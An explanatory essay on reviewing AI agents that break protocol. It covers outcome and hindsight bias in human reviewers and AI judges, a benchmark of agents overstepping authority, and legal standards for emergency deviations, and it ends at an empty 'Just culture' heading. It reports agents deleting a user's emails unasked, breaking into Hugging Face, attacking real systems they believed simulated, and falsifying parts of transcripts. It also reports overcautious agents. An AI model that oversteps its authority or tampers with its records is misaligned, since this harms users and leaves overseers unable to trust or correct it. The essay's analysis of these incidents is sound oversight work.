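# Judging whether an AI agent was right to break protocol after an incident

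## What reviewers judge, and why the result misleads

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little human input between the steps. It may read files, run commands, send emails or change records, and the result of each step shapes the next. The OECD explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy". Software called the harness feeds the model inputs and carries out its tool calls. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. Reviewing an incident also means evaluating both.

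Companies that deploy agents give them rules as well as tasks. When an agent breaks a rule and things go wrong, or unexpectedly well, a reviewer must decide whether the agent was right to break it, given what it knew at the time. The reviewer usually knows the outcome by then, which makes it harder to judge the decision fairly.

### Trajectories, protocols and deviations

A trajectory, which engineers also call a transcript or trace, is the full record, in order, of the inputs, reasoning text, actions and tool results in one agent run. It can differ from what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

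The protocol consists of the instructions, permissions and procedures that applied to the agent during the run. A deviation is an action the protocol forbade, or the omission of one it required. The decision point is the step in the trajectory at which the agent committed to the deviation. In older software, the limits are mostly mechanical, since a program without the right access cannot perform the operation. Agents receive many of their limits in ordinary language, which is vaguer, and they can often do things they are not permitted to do.

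*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how often agents overstep their authority. The team started from 44 documented cases of overstepping and wrote each one up as a contract with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the specific actions outside the agent's authority. From these they built 286 tasks, ran four models on them under various settings, and scored completion and overstepping separately. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Among the 6,327 runs in which the agent completed the task, the share was 19.1%, so a reviewer who knew only that an agent had succeeded could infer almost nothing about whether it had stayed within its authority.

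The paper opens with a user who asks an agent which emails in a work inbox could be deleted. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already deleted a few emails. All of them were promotions, and the user has lost nothing. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a breach because it takes away the user's control over what the agent does in the user's name. On their account, a reviewer can determine whether a deviation occurred without considering the consequences.

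Whether the deviation was right is harder to judge, and counting breaches doesn't settle it. Agents also fail their users by being too timid. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of the failures that users report, counted 276 cases in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 in which it stopped to ask when it should have gone ahead. Some deviations also serve the user well. Anthropic describes a Claude model that found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test. The model failed the test as written, but it found the customer a better solution than the test's designers had in mind.

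### Who reviews, and what for

Incident investigators look for causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts these into system factors, such as training data and the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as an ambiguous request or a broken tool; and "cognitive errors", meaning visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Outsiders sometimes investigate these causes. After agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three researchers from the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done and why. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that METR wants such investigations to also establish whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root causes.

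Developers have to decide whether a bad episode is a reason to hold back a model's release, or at least to test for something new. In its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic reported that it had added the behaviours it found to its pre-release testing. Employers, clients and courts ask who should be held responsible for the damage, and in professional settings that may be the person who delegated the task.

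A wrong verdict can also affect later models if it is used in training. Developers improve models partly by giving a run or a step a score, called the reward label, and training the model towards higher scores. Ezell and colleagues give the example of developers who reward agents for refusing malicious requests and end up with agents that refuse too much. Similarly, a reviewer who marks down every deviation that ended badly and approves those that ended well would be training the next model on results that partly reflect luck.

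AI judges, language models that grade the output or behaviour of other models, now do much of the reading. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that receive the agent's whole trajectory and their own tools for checking it.

### A good decision can end badly

All these reviewers need to separate the quality of a decision from the quality of its result. The decision theorist Ward Edwards explained in 1984 that a decision under uncertainty is "a bet", and one judges a bet by the stakes and the odds. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) explains to managers that a poker play that wins 51% of the time is correct, even though it loses nearly half the hands. It adds that poker players have a disparaging word, "resulting", for judging such a play by a hand it lost.

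Crossing the two qualities gives four cases.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | An agent lists the emails it would delete and waits. The user approves the list. | An agent sends invoices with the tool that has worked in 90% of past runs. This run fails, and someone has to redo it by hand. |
| **Unsound decision** | An agent whose job is only to suggest deletions deletes the emails itself. All of them turn out to be promotions. | An agent with leave to consult a forum, but not to post there, posts the user's private code. Strangers can now read it. |

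Reviewers can see the result when the review begins, but they have to work to establish whether the decision was sound, so they are tempted to judge the decision by its result. This shortcut happens to give the correct answer in the top left and bottom right cells, so it can pass for good judgement for a long time.

The invoice case comes from an experiment designed to fill all four cells. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) wrote 256 small worlds in which an agent had two interchangeable tools, one with a better record than the other. Nakayashiki scripted earlier runs so that each tool sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A language model wrote a lesson from one of these runs, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. When the better tool had failed by chance, sessions that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time,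 compared with 0.4% for sessions that saw the same record with an irrelevant note in place of the lesson.

Reviews miss the bottom left cell simply because nobody orders a review of those cases. Baron and Hershey (1988) remark in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that we rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. The gap is large for agents. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tasks in which overstepping did no direct harm to safety or privacy accounted for 36.6% of all overstepping. A company that opens a review only after damage would not review those runs.

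### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Knowing the result can bias a reviewer's verdict in two ways. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result even though the result adds nothing relevant to what the reviewer already knows about the decision. Hindsight bias is thinking an event was more foreseeable than it was because one knows it happened. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who in August 2008 thought Barack Obama had a 60% chance of winning, but after his victory in November recalls that estimate as at least 80%.

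The invoice agent's case illustrates the difference between hindsight bias and outcome bias. The agent chose a tool that fails in one run out of ten, and the tool failed. A reviewer with hindsight bias overestimates that risk after reading the log, concluding that it must have been more like 40% and that the agent should have noticed. A reviewer with outcome bias may correctly put the risk at 10% and agree that the other tool was worse, but still give the agent a lower mark than if the invoices had gone out.

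Baron and Hershey describe two ways the result can affect the verdict. It can change the reviewer's estimate of the odds, which then changes the rating, or it can change the rating directly and leave the estimate untouched. Both effects can occur at once and add up, and experiments have found each of them in people. Giving a reviewer the true odds prevents the first effect but not the second.

A reviewer can learn from what happened without making either error. Roese and Vohs distinguish between using new knowledge to guide later decisions and using it to judge earlier ones. They describe a malpractice case in which one doctor finds no tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the naked eye, and a second doctor, holding a later X-ray with an unmistakable growth, testifies that the first should have seen it. The later X-ray should guide the patient's treatment from now on, but it is not evidence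 of what the first doctor could have seen. The law in many countries likewise judges defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted.

### What the actor knew, what the judge knows

Whether a result is irrelevant depends on who knew what. Baron and Hershey divide information about possible outcomes and their probabilities into three classes. *Actor Information* is what the decision maker knew at the time but the judge does not know. *Judge Information* is what the judge knows during the review but the decision maker did not know. *Joint Information* is what both have. The result is normally Judge Information.

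When the actor knew relevant things that the reviewer doesn't, the result is a legitimate clue to them. A reviewer who has no idea what odds an engineer was facing may reasonably suspect, after a crash, that they were poor. But if the reviewer knows everything relevant that the actor knew, the result adds nothing, and any influence it has on the rating is bias. Baron and Hershey created that condition in their experiments by telling people all the odds. Reviews of human decisions seldom come close to it, since there is no full record of what, for example, a surgeon saw and thought during an operation.

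With agents a reviewer can get much closer. A well-kept log holds the instructions, every page and file the agent opened, every reply from a tool, the reasoning text and the time of each step. Most of what would have been Actor Information in a human case becomes joint, and the excuse for letting the result fill the gaps shrinks accordingly. (The same log usually runs on past the decision point, so a reviewer who reads it to the end picks up the result along with everything else.)

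The log does not show everything that drove the action, since the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, can omit some of it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier studies, that an agent's stated plans and reasons may be plausible justifications after the fact rather than causes of what it did. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, which is what the models had written. In September, after closer study, it said it should not have made such strong claims about belief from the models' own statements.

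A trajectory can also omit facts about the agent's surroundings. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose screenshots may not show whether someone accepted a data policy in an earlier session. Agents can even tamper with the record. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their account of the Hugging Face break-in, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Reviewers therefore still have to check a trajectory, even though it is far better evidence than a surgeon's memory.

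### The database failover

Suppose an agent looks after a company's database. A second machine holds a backup copy, and the protocol forbids the agent from switching the service to that copy (a "failover") without human approval. One night, the main database's disk is filling up. The agent calls for a human, and nobody answers.

The agent can wait, slow down incoming writes, or switch to the backup. Slowing down writes, the new data that applications send for storage, is permitted by the protocol and makes the disk fill more slowly, but it somewhat harms customers. Switching ends the trouble with the disk, but the backup may be out of date, in which case recent data are lost. Checking the backup first makes this loss much less likely but doesn't rule it out. The probabilities below describe the situation before the agent acts, and the harms are in arbitrary units.

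| Option | Needs approval? | Certain cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | No | None | 70% chance of an outage costing 100 |
| Slow incoming writes | No | 10 | 20% chance of the same outage |
| Check the backup, then switch | Yes | None | 5% chance that the backup is out of date, costing 400 |
| Switch without checking | Yes | None | 30% chance that the backup is out of date, costing 400 |

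The agent switches. The backup is out of date, and the company loses data.

The switch is the deviation, and the decision point is the step at which the agent issued the command. The reviewer has to find out from the trajectory whether the agent checked the backup beforehand. The reviewer opens that trajectory the next morning, already knowing about the lost data.

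## How far the outcome sways human and AI reviewers

Psychologists have studied how knowing the outcome of a decision affects a reviewer's judgement of it since the 1970s. They usually give two groups the same decision with different outcomes, or tell only one group the outcome, and then compare the groups' judgements. A few researchers have run similar experiments on language models, though most work on AI judges concerns other biases.

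### Harm looks likelier once it has happened

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. As Baron and Hershey describe the method, Fischhoff gave people an account of a situation and asked how probable various endings were. He told some readers the actual ending and asked what probability they would have given without knowing it, or what other readers would give. They gave that ending a higher probability than people who didn't know it. Readers also rated how relevant each detail of the account was, and their ratings depended on which ending they had learned.

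Both effects can influence the reviewer of the failover. Suppose the log shows that the last copy to the backup ran slowly. That entry was one line among thousands during the night, but in the morning the reviewer sees it as a warning and overestimates the chance that the backup was out of date.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this with a question of legal liability. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay someone to operate it through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year. If ice or debris caught under the bridge and dammed the river, the flood would cost about $1 million. The operator was therefore worth the money only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%, and the students heard instructions to decide by that rule.

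One group heard the case as a planning hearing before any flood, and six of its 25 members (24%) wanted the operator. A second group heard the same witnesses at a trial after a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to go by the information available when the city made its choice, and 15 of 26 (57.7%) found the city liable. Both groups heard that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge.

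A third group heard the trial with a warning added. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently, and the city's lawyer asked them to imagine a winter without a flood. Of these 25 students, 14 (56.0%) still found the city liable. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the students may never have imagined other outcomes. In earlier studies where doing so helped, people had to state or write down their reasons.

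The groups were small, and timing wasn't the only difference between the trial and the planning hearing, because a trial is about blame. Students at the trial gave higher probability estimates overall, consistent with hindsight bias. But the average among those who found the city liable was 17.8%, hardly more than the 15.9% among those who had wanted the operator in advance. Some students may have settled on a verdict first and then picked a number on the matching side of 10%. A reviewer who writes "the risk was obviously above our threshold" the morning after an incident could be doing the same, and readers couldn't tell from the written figure.

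### The same operation, rated after success and after death

In the drawbridge case the students had to estimate the odds themselves. Baron and Hershey wanted to know whether the result still matters when the odds are fixed, so they stated them. In their first experiment a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. (An agent that checks the backup before switching runs a 5% risk of losing data, so the two gambles are not far apart.)

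Twenty students rated this and other medical decisions on a seven-point scale. Baron and Hershey reminded them to judge the decision itself and the thinking that went into it.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | Plainly right; nobody could excuse choosing otherwise |
| 2 | Right on balance |
| 1 | Right, though the other choice was also defensible |
| 0 | Neither choice beats the other |
| −1 | Wrong, but within reason |
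| −2 | Wrong on balance |
| −3 | Wrong, with no excuse for it |

Students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in their ending, the average gap was 0.70 points. That probably understates the effect, because every student saw both versions, separated by other cases, and many said they remembered and repeated their first answer. Students rated the two versions equally in 46.4% of the pairs, the success higher in 44.3%, and the failure higher in 9.3%.

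Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven still rated successful cases higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but each of those four had rated the successful cases higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people. This time each person saw only one ending, as someone reviewing an incident does.

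| Who chose the operation | 1988, success | 1988, failure | 2023, success | 2023, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. In the 2023 experiment, d was 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's; 0.8 is usually considered large. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing these directly with the 1988 figures because the design had changed. Neither experiment included a group that read no ending, so it is unclear whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

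The newer participants also held different views about whether the outcome should count. Only 44 said that one should probably or definitely ignore it when evaluating the decision, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant one should definitely consider it. (Some may have been thinking of the *possible* outcomes, which are reasonable to consider.) Even those 44 rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96), a d of 0.64. That estimate is rough because the group was so small, but the 1988 students showed the same pattern.

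### Gambles, missed chances and trust

Readers of the medical story may have suspected that the physician knew something about this patient, in which case the death could be a fair clue to the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey therefore ran a version with money, in which a fair roulette wheel determined the outcome. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

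Their ratings also depended on what would have happened if the man had chosen the other option. When he took the certain $200, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Across all the gambles in the experiment, the result of the chosen option moved ratings by about 10 points and the result of the rejected option by about 5. Reviews of software incidents often uncover both results. If engineers work out the next day that the main database's disk would have lasted until morning, the failover will look even worse, although the agent had no way to know that.

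Results also affect how far people trust the decision maker afterwards. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them and that they would share the winnings. A red card won $20 and a black card won nothing. One deck was half red, and the other's mix was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. A red card from the unknown deck is some evidence that it holds many red cards, so the classmate who switched after losing reasoned better than the one who switched after winning. Yet when the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing. A company that widens an agent's permissions after a run of good results, without looking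 at how the agent got them, could easily promote the worse decision maker.

### Why people do it

Misjudged probability cannot fully explain the outcome bias in experiments that stated the odds, unless people disbelieved those odds. Baron and Hershey think that some may have. They also tested whether a result draws attention to the arguments that fit it. A death on the operating table, for example, makes the risk of surgery vivid, even when the reviewer tries to think back to the time before. In their second experiment, 41 people rated the decisions and the importance of various arguments. When a physician had chosen the operation, arguments in favour gained weight relative to arguments against after a success. There was no such shift when patients had chosen the operation or when the decision was about a medical test, though the outcome bias remained. The shift seems to be real but to explain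 only part of the bias, and Baron and Hershey could not explain why it appeared in only some cases.

Habit may also explain why outcomes sway reviewers. Bad results often do come from bad decisions, and people may apply that useful rule even in cases designed so that it doesn't hold. A few participants openly defended their use of the outcome, and some treated luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Aiyer and colleagues found that people also thought others were more likely to have made the same choice when it had ended well. This suggests that the result changes the reviewer's idea of what a normal person would do, which is a problem for any standard that asks what a reasonable operator would have done.

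Research on hindsight bias also identifies causal reasoning as a source of the bias. After an event, people look for what led to it, collecting the facts that pointed towards it and giving little weight to those that suggested a different outcome. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, a summary of a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, reports that hindsight bias comes from effortful thinking and disappears when people lack the mental capacity to work out an explanation. A longer and more thorough review may therefore strengthen the bias, unless the reviewer spends some of the effort considering how the same facts could have led to a different outcome.

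### Nurses, police searches and judges

Studies have found that outcomes sway the judgment of professionals, not just students. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies that found hindsight bias in surgeons appraising surgical cases and in physicians assessing a diagnosis. Baron and Hershey discuss a 1981 experiment in which Mitchell and Kalb had nurses read about other nurses' lapses, such as leaving a bed rail down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others nothing happened. The outcome changed how likely the readers thought a fall had been and how responsible they held the nurse.

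The harmless version of that story is a near miss, and it shows how easily a real lapse can pass for acceptable work. But the experiment is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Baron and Hershey point out that an experienced nurse might infer something about the patient from a fall, for instance that she was not alert, which the colleague at the bedside could have seen. The readers may have been making a sensible guess about the facts. "Responsible" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to who should answer for the damage as well as to how well someone decided.

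Police searches are closer to the case of an agent that breaks a rule and gets away with it. What a search turns up does not affect whether it was legal. In a 1989 study (cited by Kamin and Rachlinski), Casper, Benedict and Perry asked two groups, students and adults called for jury service, to consider a lawsuit against police officers accused of searching illegally. Both groups sympathised more with the person suing when the search had found nothing than when it had found damning evidence.

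Aiyer and colleagues cite some evidence from outside the laboratory. A 2015 study by Lefgren, Platt and Price found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win. This was true even of narrow losses, which gave coaches little information and hardly more reason to reconsider their strategy than a narrow win would have.

Evidence on whether outcomes sway professional judges was sparse and mixed before Oeberst and Goeckenjan's experiment. They recruited 84 German judges at training courses and gave them all the same criminal negligence case, but only half the judges read the harmful ending. Under German law, as in many systems, negligence requires that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Judges who knew the ending rated the harm as significantly more foreseeable and, as a result, were more likely to find the defendant negligent. The law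 requires judges to assess the case from the defendant's position at the time, which these judges could not fully do. They were 31 years old on average and had at most eight years of trial experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about more experienced judges.

Oeberst and Goeckenjan found that judges who knew the outcome and judges who didn't differed on how foreseeable the particular harm had been. The two groups did not differ significantly when asked how foreseeable *some* harm had been, without specifying which. The researchers suspect that this vaguer question meant different things to the two groups, since judges who knew the outcome would have had it in mind while the others had to guess. For anyone writing review questions, this suggests that hindsight may affect answers to "could the agent have foreseen trouble?" and "could it have foreseen that the backup was out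 of date?" differently.

### Language models that know the ending

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) directly tested how knowing the outcome affects language models' judgments. The four models tested (GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b) are several generations old, so the results don't describe current AI judges, but they are still worth knowing because the study's design is clean.

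The team reused an experiment that Kneer and Skoczeń ran on people. The reader gets a short story about a risky act and estimates the probability of harm. Then the story ends, either neutrally or badly, and the reader answers six questions: how probable the harm was, whether the person in the story had good reason to think it wouldn't happen, how reckless and how negligent that person was, and how much blame and punishment they deserved. People's answers to five of the six questions differed with the ending, even though they had just given their own estimate. The largest effect in people was a d of 0.83.

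For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the answers to all six questions differed depending on the ending, with effect sizes (d) from 1.43 to 5.97. Each model had its own earlier estimate in its context when it answered. Gemini Pro's answers differed significantly only on the two probability questions, but it gave only 28 usable responses out of 100.

Those very large values of d are hard to compare with people's because d divides the shift in answers by their spread, and a model's answers vary much less than a crowd's. The average spread was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people, so if the models had shifted exactly as far as people did, their d would have been about 1.5 rather than 0.83. The difference in spread doesn't obviously explain values of 4 or 5, although the spread on a particular question may have been far below the average. It seems safe to conclude that the models were at least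 as sensitive to the outcome as people, and probably more so.

In a second experiment, each model saw both endings of the story together. This greatly reduces the effect of the outcome in people, who notice that the two acts were identical. GPT-4 was even more consistent than people. It put the probability of harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 of its usable trials, and its ratings of negligence and recklessness no longer differed significantly between endings. It still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. For Claude 2.1, the ending's effect on negligence ratings fell from a d of 5.77 to 1.73, which is still very large, while its effect on blame grew from 4.47 to 6.37. Llama 2 became more sensitive to the ending on all but one question. Showing both endings together may therefore reduce the effect in one model but leave it unchanged or increase it in another.

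Answers about blame and punishment are the weakest evidence that the outcome has distorted a model's judgment. Baron and Hershey note that punishing worse consequences more severely can make sense as a general rule, so a model that does so hasn't necessarily misjudged the decision. The answers about probability and negligence are more worrying.

Newer evidence on how knowing the outcome affects models' judgements is thinner. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) cites a paper by Matsuura and colleagues on clinical reasoning among studies showing that access to an outcome, or to later information, can alter a judgement. Ling's own experiment, on a related problem, asked a language model to diagnose 181 patients, all of whom it could diagnose correctly from the complete file. The model was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests for information, made one at a time. When it first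 saw the whole file, without the diagnosis, and picked the three most useful facts, a fresh session working from those facts was right in 73.5%.

Some of that gap arose because some requests returned nothing or a fact already known. When Ling gave both sides the same number of facts, the gap was still about 30 percentage points. In 64.6% of cases, the model did not reach within six requests the fact it ranked first once it could see everything. The experiment did not test outcome bias, because nobody rated a decision. But a reviewer with a finished log is in much the same position as the model once it could see everything. The check that would have settled the matter stands out in the complete record, so the reviewer may assume that it stood out at the time.

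In Nakayashiki's experiment with the invoice tools, an unlucky failure led some sessions to pick the worse tool. That result concerns what agents learn from their runs and how they choose, rather than how they judge. The direct test for judges would be to give a current model the failover log twice, once with an intact backup and once with an outdated one, and compare its ratings of the switch.

### What else sways an AI judge

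Of the catalogued errors that AI judges make, "fallacy oversight" is the closest to outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes it as ignoring logical errors in the steps of an argument and looking only at whether the final result is correct. The paper's example is an answer that correctly says 3.8 is greater than 3.11 but gives the nonsensical reason that it has fewer digits. A judge that makes this error would presumably also approve of an agent that switched databases for a bad reason and happened to find the backup up to date.

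Brown and colleagues tested whether somebody else's opinion can override what a judge has seen. Their judges could use tools to inspect the files or database that the agent had worked on. In one run, the agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the run 0.99. In one added sentence, the researchers then falsely told the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and found some requirements unmet. The judge again confirmed the 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

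Across four AI judges and five sets of tasks, a false sentence about the work overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about 10%. A flat assertion overturned far more of them than a request to check for a problem, "definitely" overturned more than "might", and a claim from a domain expert overturned more than one from another AI judge. On four of the five sets of tasks, the false sentence was more likely to make judges condemn good work than approve bad work.

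This is confirmation bias and deference to authority. The judges had to say whether a task had succeeded, and the sentence gave them a false opinion on that question. In outcome bias, a true result sways the judgment of something other than the result. The two kinds of bias will often occur together. A ticket headed "Agent error: customer data lost" gives the judge both the outcome of the failover and somebody's opinion of it, and the opinion may be more harmful.

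Brown and colleagues also found that in about 70% of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then overruled itself to agree with the note. These two models were more likely to defer to the note in runs where they investigated longer. The correlation is weak (around 0.2), the two open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern, and hard cases may take longer and leave more room for doubt. Still, the correlation fits the finding that hindsight bias in people comes from effortful reasoning, so telling judges to look harder is unlikely to be enough.

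A warning worked better on the one model Brown and colleagues tried it on than on Kamin and Rachlinski's students. One line telling the judge to distrust any earlier verdict cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced how often the note corrected a mistaken judge, from 30% to 12%. The warning described the exact trick being used, so this result doesn't establish whether a similar line would protect a judge against a true and vivid outcome.

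Better models may help somewhat. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight AI judges on two older problems, favoring an answer because of its position and favoring longer answers. The weakest judge changed 32% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and the strongest judges still changed 11.7% to 14.7%. Having several judges vote did not reliably remove such errors, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

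## What makes a deviation justified

A reviewer who has not decided beforehand what counts as a good reason will tend to judge the deviation by how much data was lost. Pilots, ships' masters, police officers and company directors all make decisions that can look terrible afterwards, so lawmakers and judges have had to settle what each must show to justify a decision and whose view of the situation counts. Some of these standards are much more forgiving than others.

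### Pilots and ships' masters

In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, an American captain may depart from the flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency", according to eCFR's online text of the federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then require a written report. A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also notify the controllers as soon as possible, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

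The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Chritton v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1989) shows that the exception is narrower than it sounds. One night in October 1985, William Chritton, an air ambulance helicopter pilot in Missouri, set off with a badly injured patient. The weather briefing had reported fog, and he had told the briefer that the tiny gap between temperature and dew point "scares me". He followed a highway at low altitude, met cloud at the highest hill on the route, turned back and hit a power line that was marked on his chart. The patient died. The FAA suspended his licence for 60 days, and an administrative judge cut this to 20.

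Chritton, a pilot, pleaded an emergency and lost, although nobody disputed that he had meant well. The court held that the weather was foreseeable and that a pilot cannot rely on an emergency he created himself. The patient's need for a hospital did not help him either, because the exception covers unforeseen trouble after take-off, not the purpose of a whole flight.

The court took the viewpoint of a prudent pilot with the chart and briefings that Chritton had. A finding of foreseeability after a fatal crash invites hindsight bias, but here Chritton's recorded words from before the flight supported it. The court also did not require the safety board to say when he should have turned back, which is more troubling. A reviewer of an agent has a step-by-step log, so they should name the decision point.

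A pilot who claims an emergency also has to produce enough facts to persuade a judge that it existed and excused the conduct. Shackelford's *Emergency defense to ATC clearance deviation requires explanation and substantiation*, a law firm's note, makes this point about an airline pilot who turned off course just after take-off and crossed active runways below 500 feet.

A ship's master can be at fault for following the rules as well as for breaking them. Rule 2 of the international collision regulations, printed in *COLREG* (2026), requires mariners to allow for special circumstances that make a departure from the rules "necessary to avoid immediate danger". Under the same rule, compliance does not excuse neglecting a precaution that good seamanship required.

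Courts have worked out the details mostly in cases about crossing ships, where one ship must keep clear and the other must hold its course and speed. Bozzi (2024), in *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, finds that courts accept a departure by the ship that must hold course if the danger is immediate and perfectly clear, and the manoeuvre is reasonably likely to avoid the collision and goes no further than necessary. The departing ship bears the burden of proof.

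Courts judge a ship's master by how the situation looked from the bridge at the time. Breaking the rules can be justified even if a collision wasn't inevitable, as long as a skilled seaman would have thought the risk imminent enough to make the manoeuvre indispensable. Because the other ship's fault usually forced the decision, judges don't expect the master to stay perfectly calm, and they don't assign blame if fuller facts later show that the master acted too soon or too late.

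In August 2020, the *MSC Apollo* collided with the *FMG Sydney* off Tianjin after failing to keep clear of it as it should have. The *Apollo*'s owners argued that the *Sydney* could have escaped by agreeing over the radio to pass on the other side and turning hard to port. The English court replied that the rules barred that turn, that it was not justified merely because it would have worked, and that an agreement between two ships could not override the rules. By the same reasoning, an agreement between two agents to skip an approval step does not count as approval.

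### Police officers and company directors

The US Supreme Court set the test for police use of force in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed orange juice, hurried out of a shop because the queue was long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped his friend's car. Other officers handcuffed Graham and ignored his friend's pleas for sugar, and Graham suffered a broken foot during the encounter. The Court held that judges must assess force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight and without regard to the officer's motives.

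Leaving out motive makes it easier to review an agent's actions, because its chain of thought may not show what drove them. The reviewer can judge whether the facts available to the agent justified the deviation without first deciding whether its stated reasons were the real ones. Defining an equivalent of the reasonable officer is harder. Training and custom help establish what a reasonable police officer would do, but there is no agreement yet on what a competent agent would do when a disk fills up at night.

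In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far back a reviewer should look. Officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes started to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and started shooting two seconds later, killing Barnes. The lower courts considered only whether Felix was in danger during those two seconds. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and required them to weigh everything that led up to the shooting, as Felix knew it at the time.

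The justices did not decide whether creating the danger counts against an officer. Under aviation law it does, and it should in agent reviews too. If the agent had started the job that was filling the disk, a reviewer who read the record only from the disk alarm onward would credit it with responding to an emergency it had caused.

Courts are most lenient with company directors. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis and in good faith, and anyone who challenges a decision must show otherwise. In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the rule to Citigroup's directors, whom shareholders had sued over losses on subprime mortgages. It cited hindsight bias as one reason to examine how directors decided rather than whether they decided correctly. A huge loss may mean that directors misjudged the risk or that they judged it well and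 were unlucky, and a court can hardly ever tell which.

Directors lose this protection if they don't inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a board that had agreed to sell its company for $55 a share when the market price was $38. The directors took two hours, saw no documents and relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. Their finance chief was in the room, and if they had asked him, they would have learned that his supporting figures were rough and had never been meant to establish the company's value. They faced no emergency that required haste. The directors pointed to what they had learned over the next four months, but the court judged them only on information "reasonably available" on the day, including what they could have learned by asking.

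Agents deserve something like the business judgment rule when they choose among options their protocol allows. If the agent had slowed the incoming writes after sensible thought and the outage had happened anyway, a reviewer should be reluctant to criticise it. But the rule protects only decisions that belong to the directors, and it doesn't cover knowingly breaking the law. An agent that takes a decision reserved for a human is much closer to the pilot or the ship's master, who has to justify the departure.

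### Just culture

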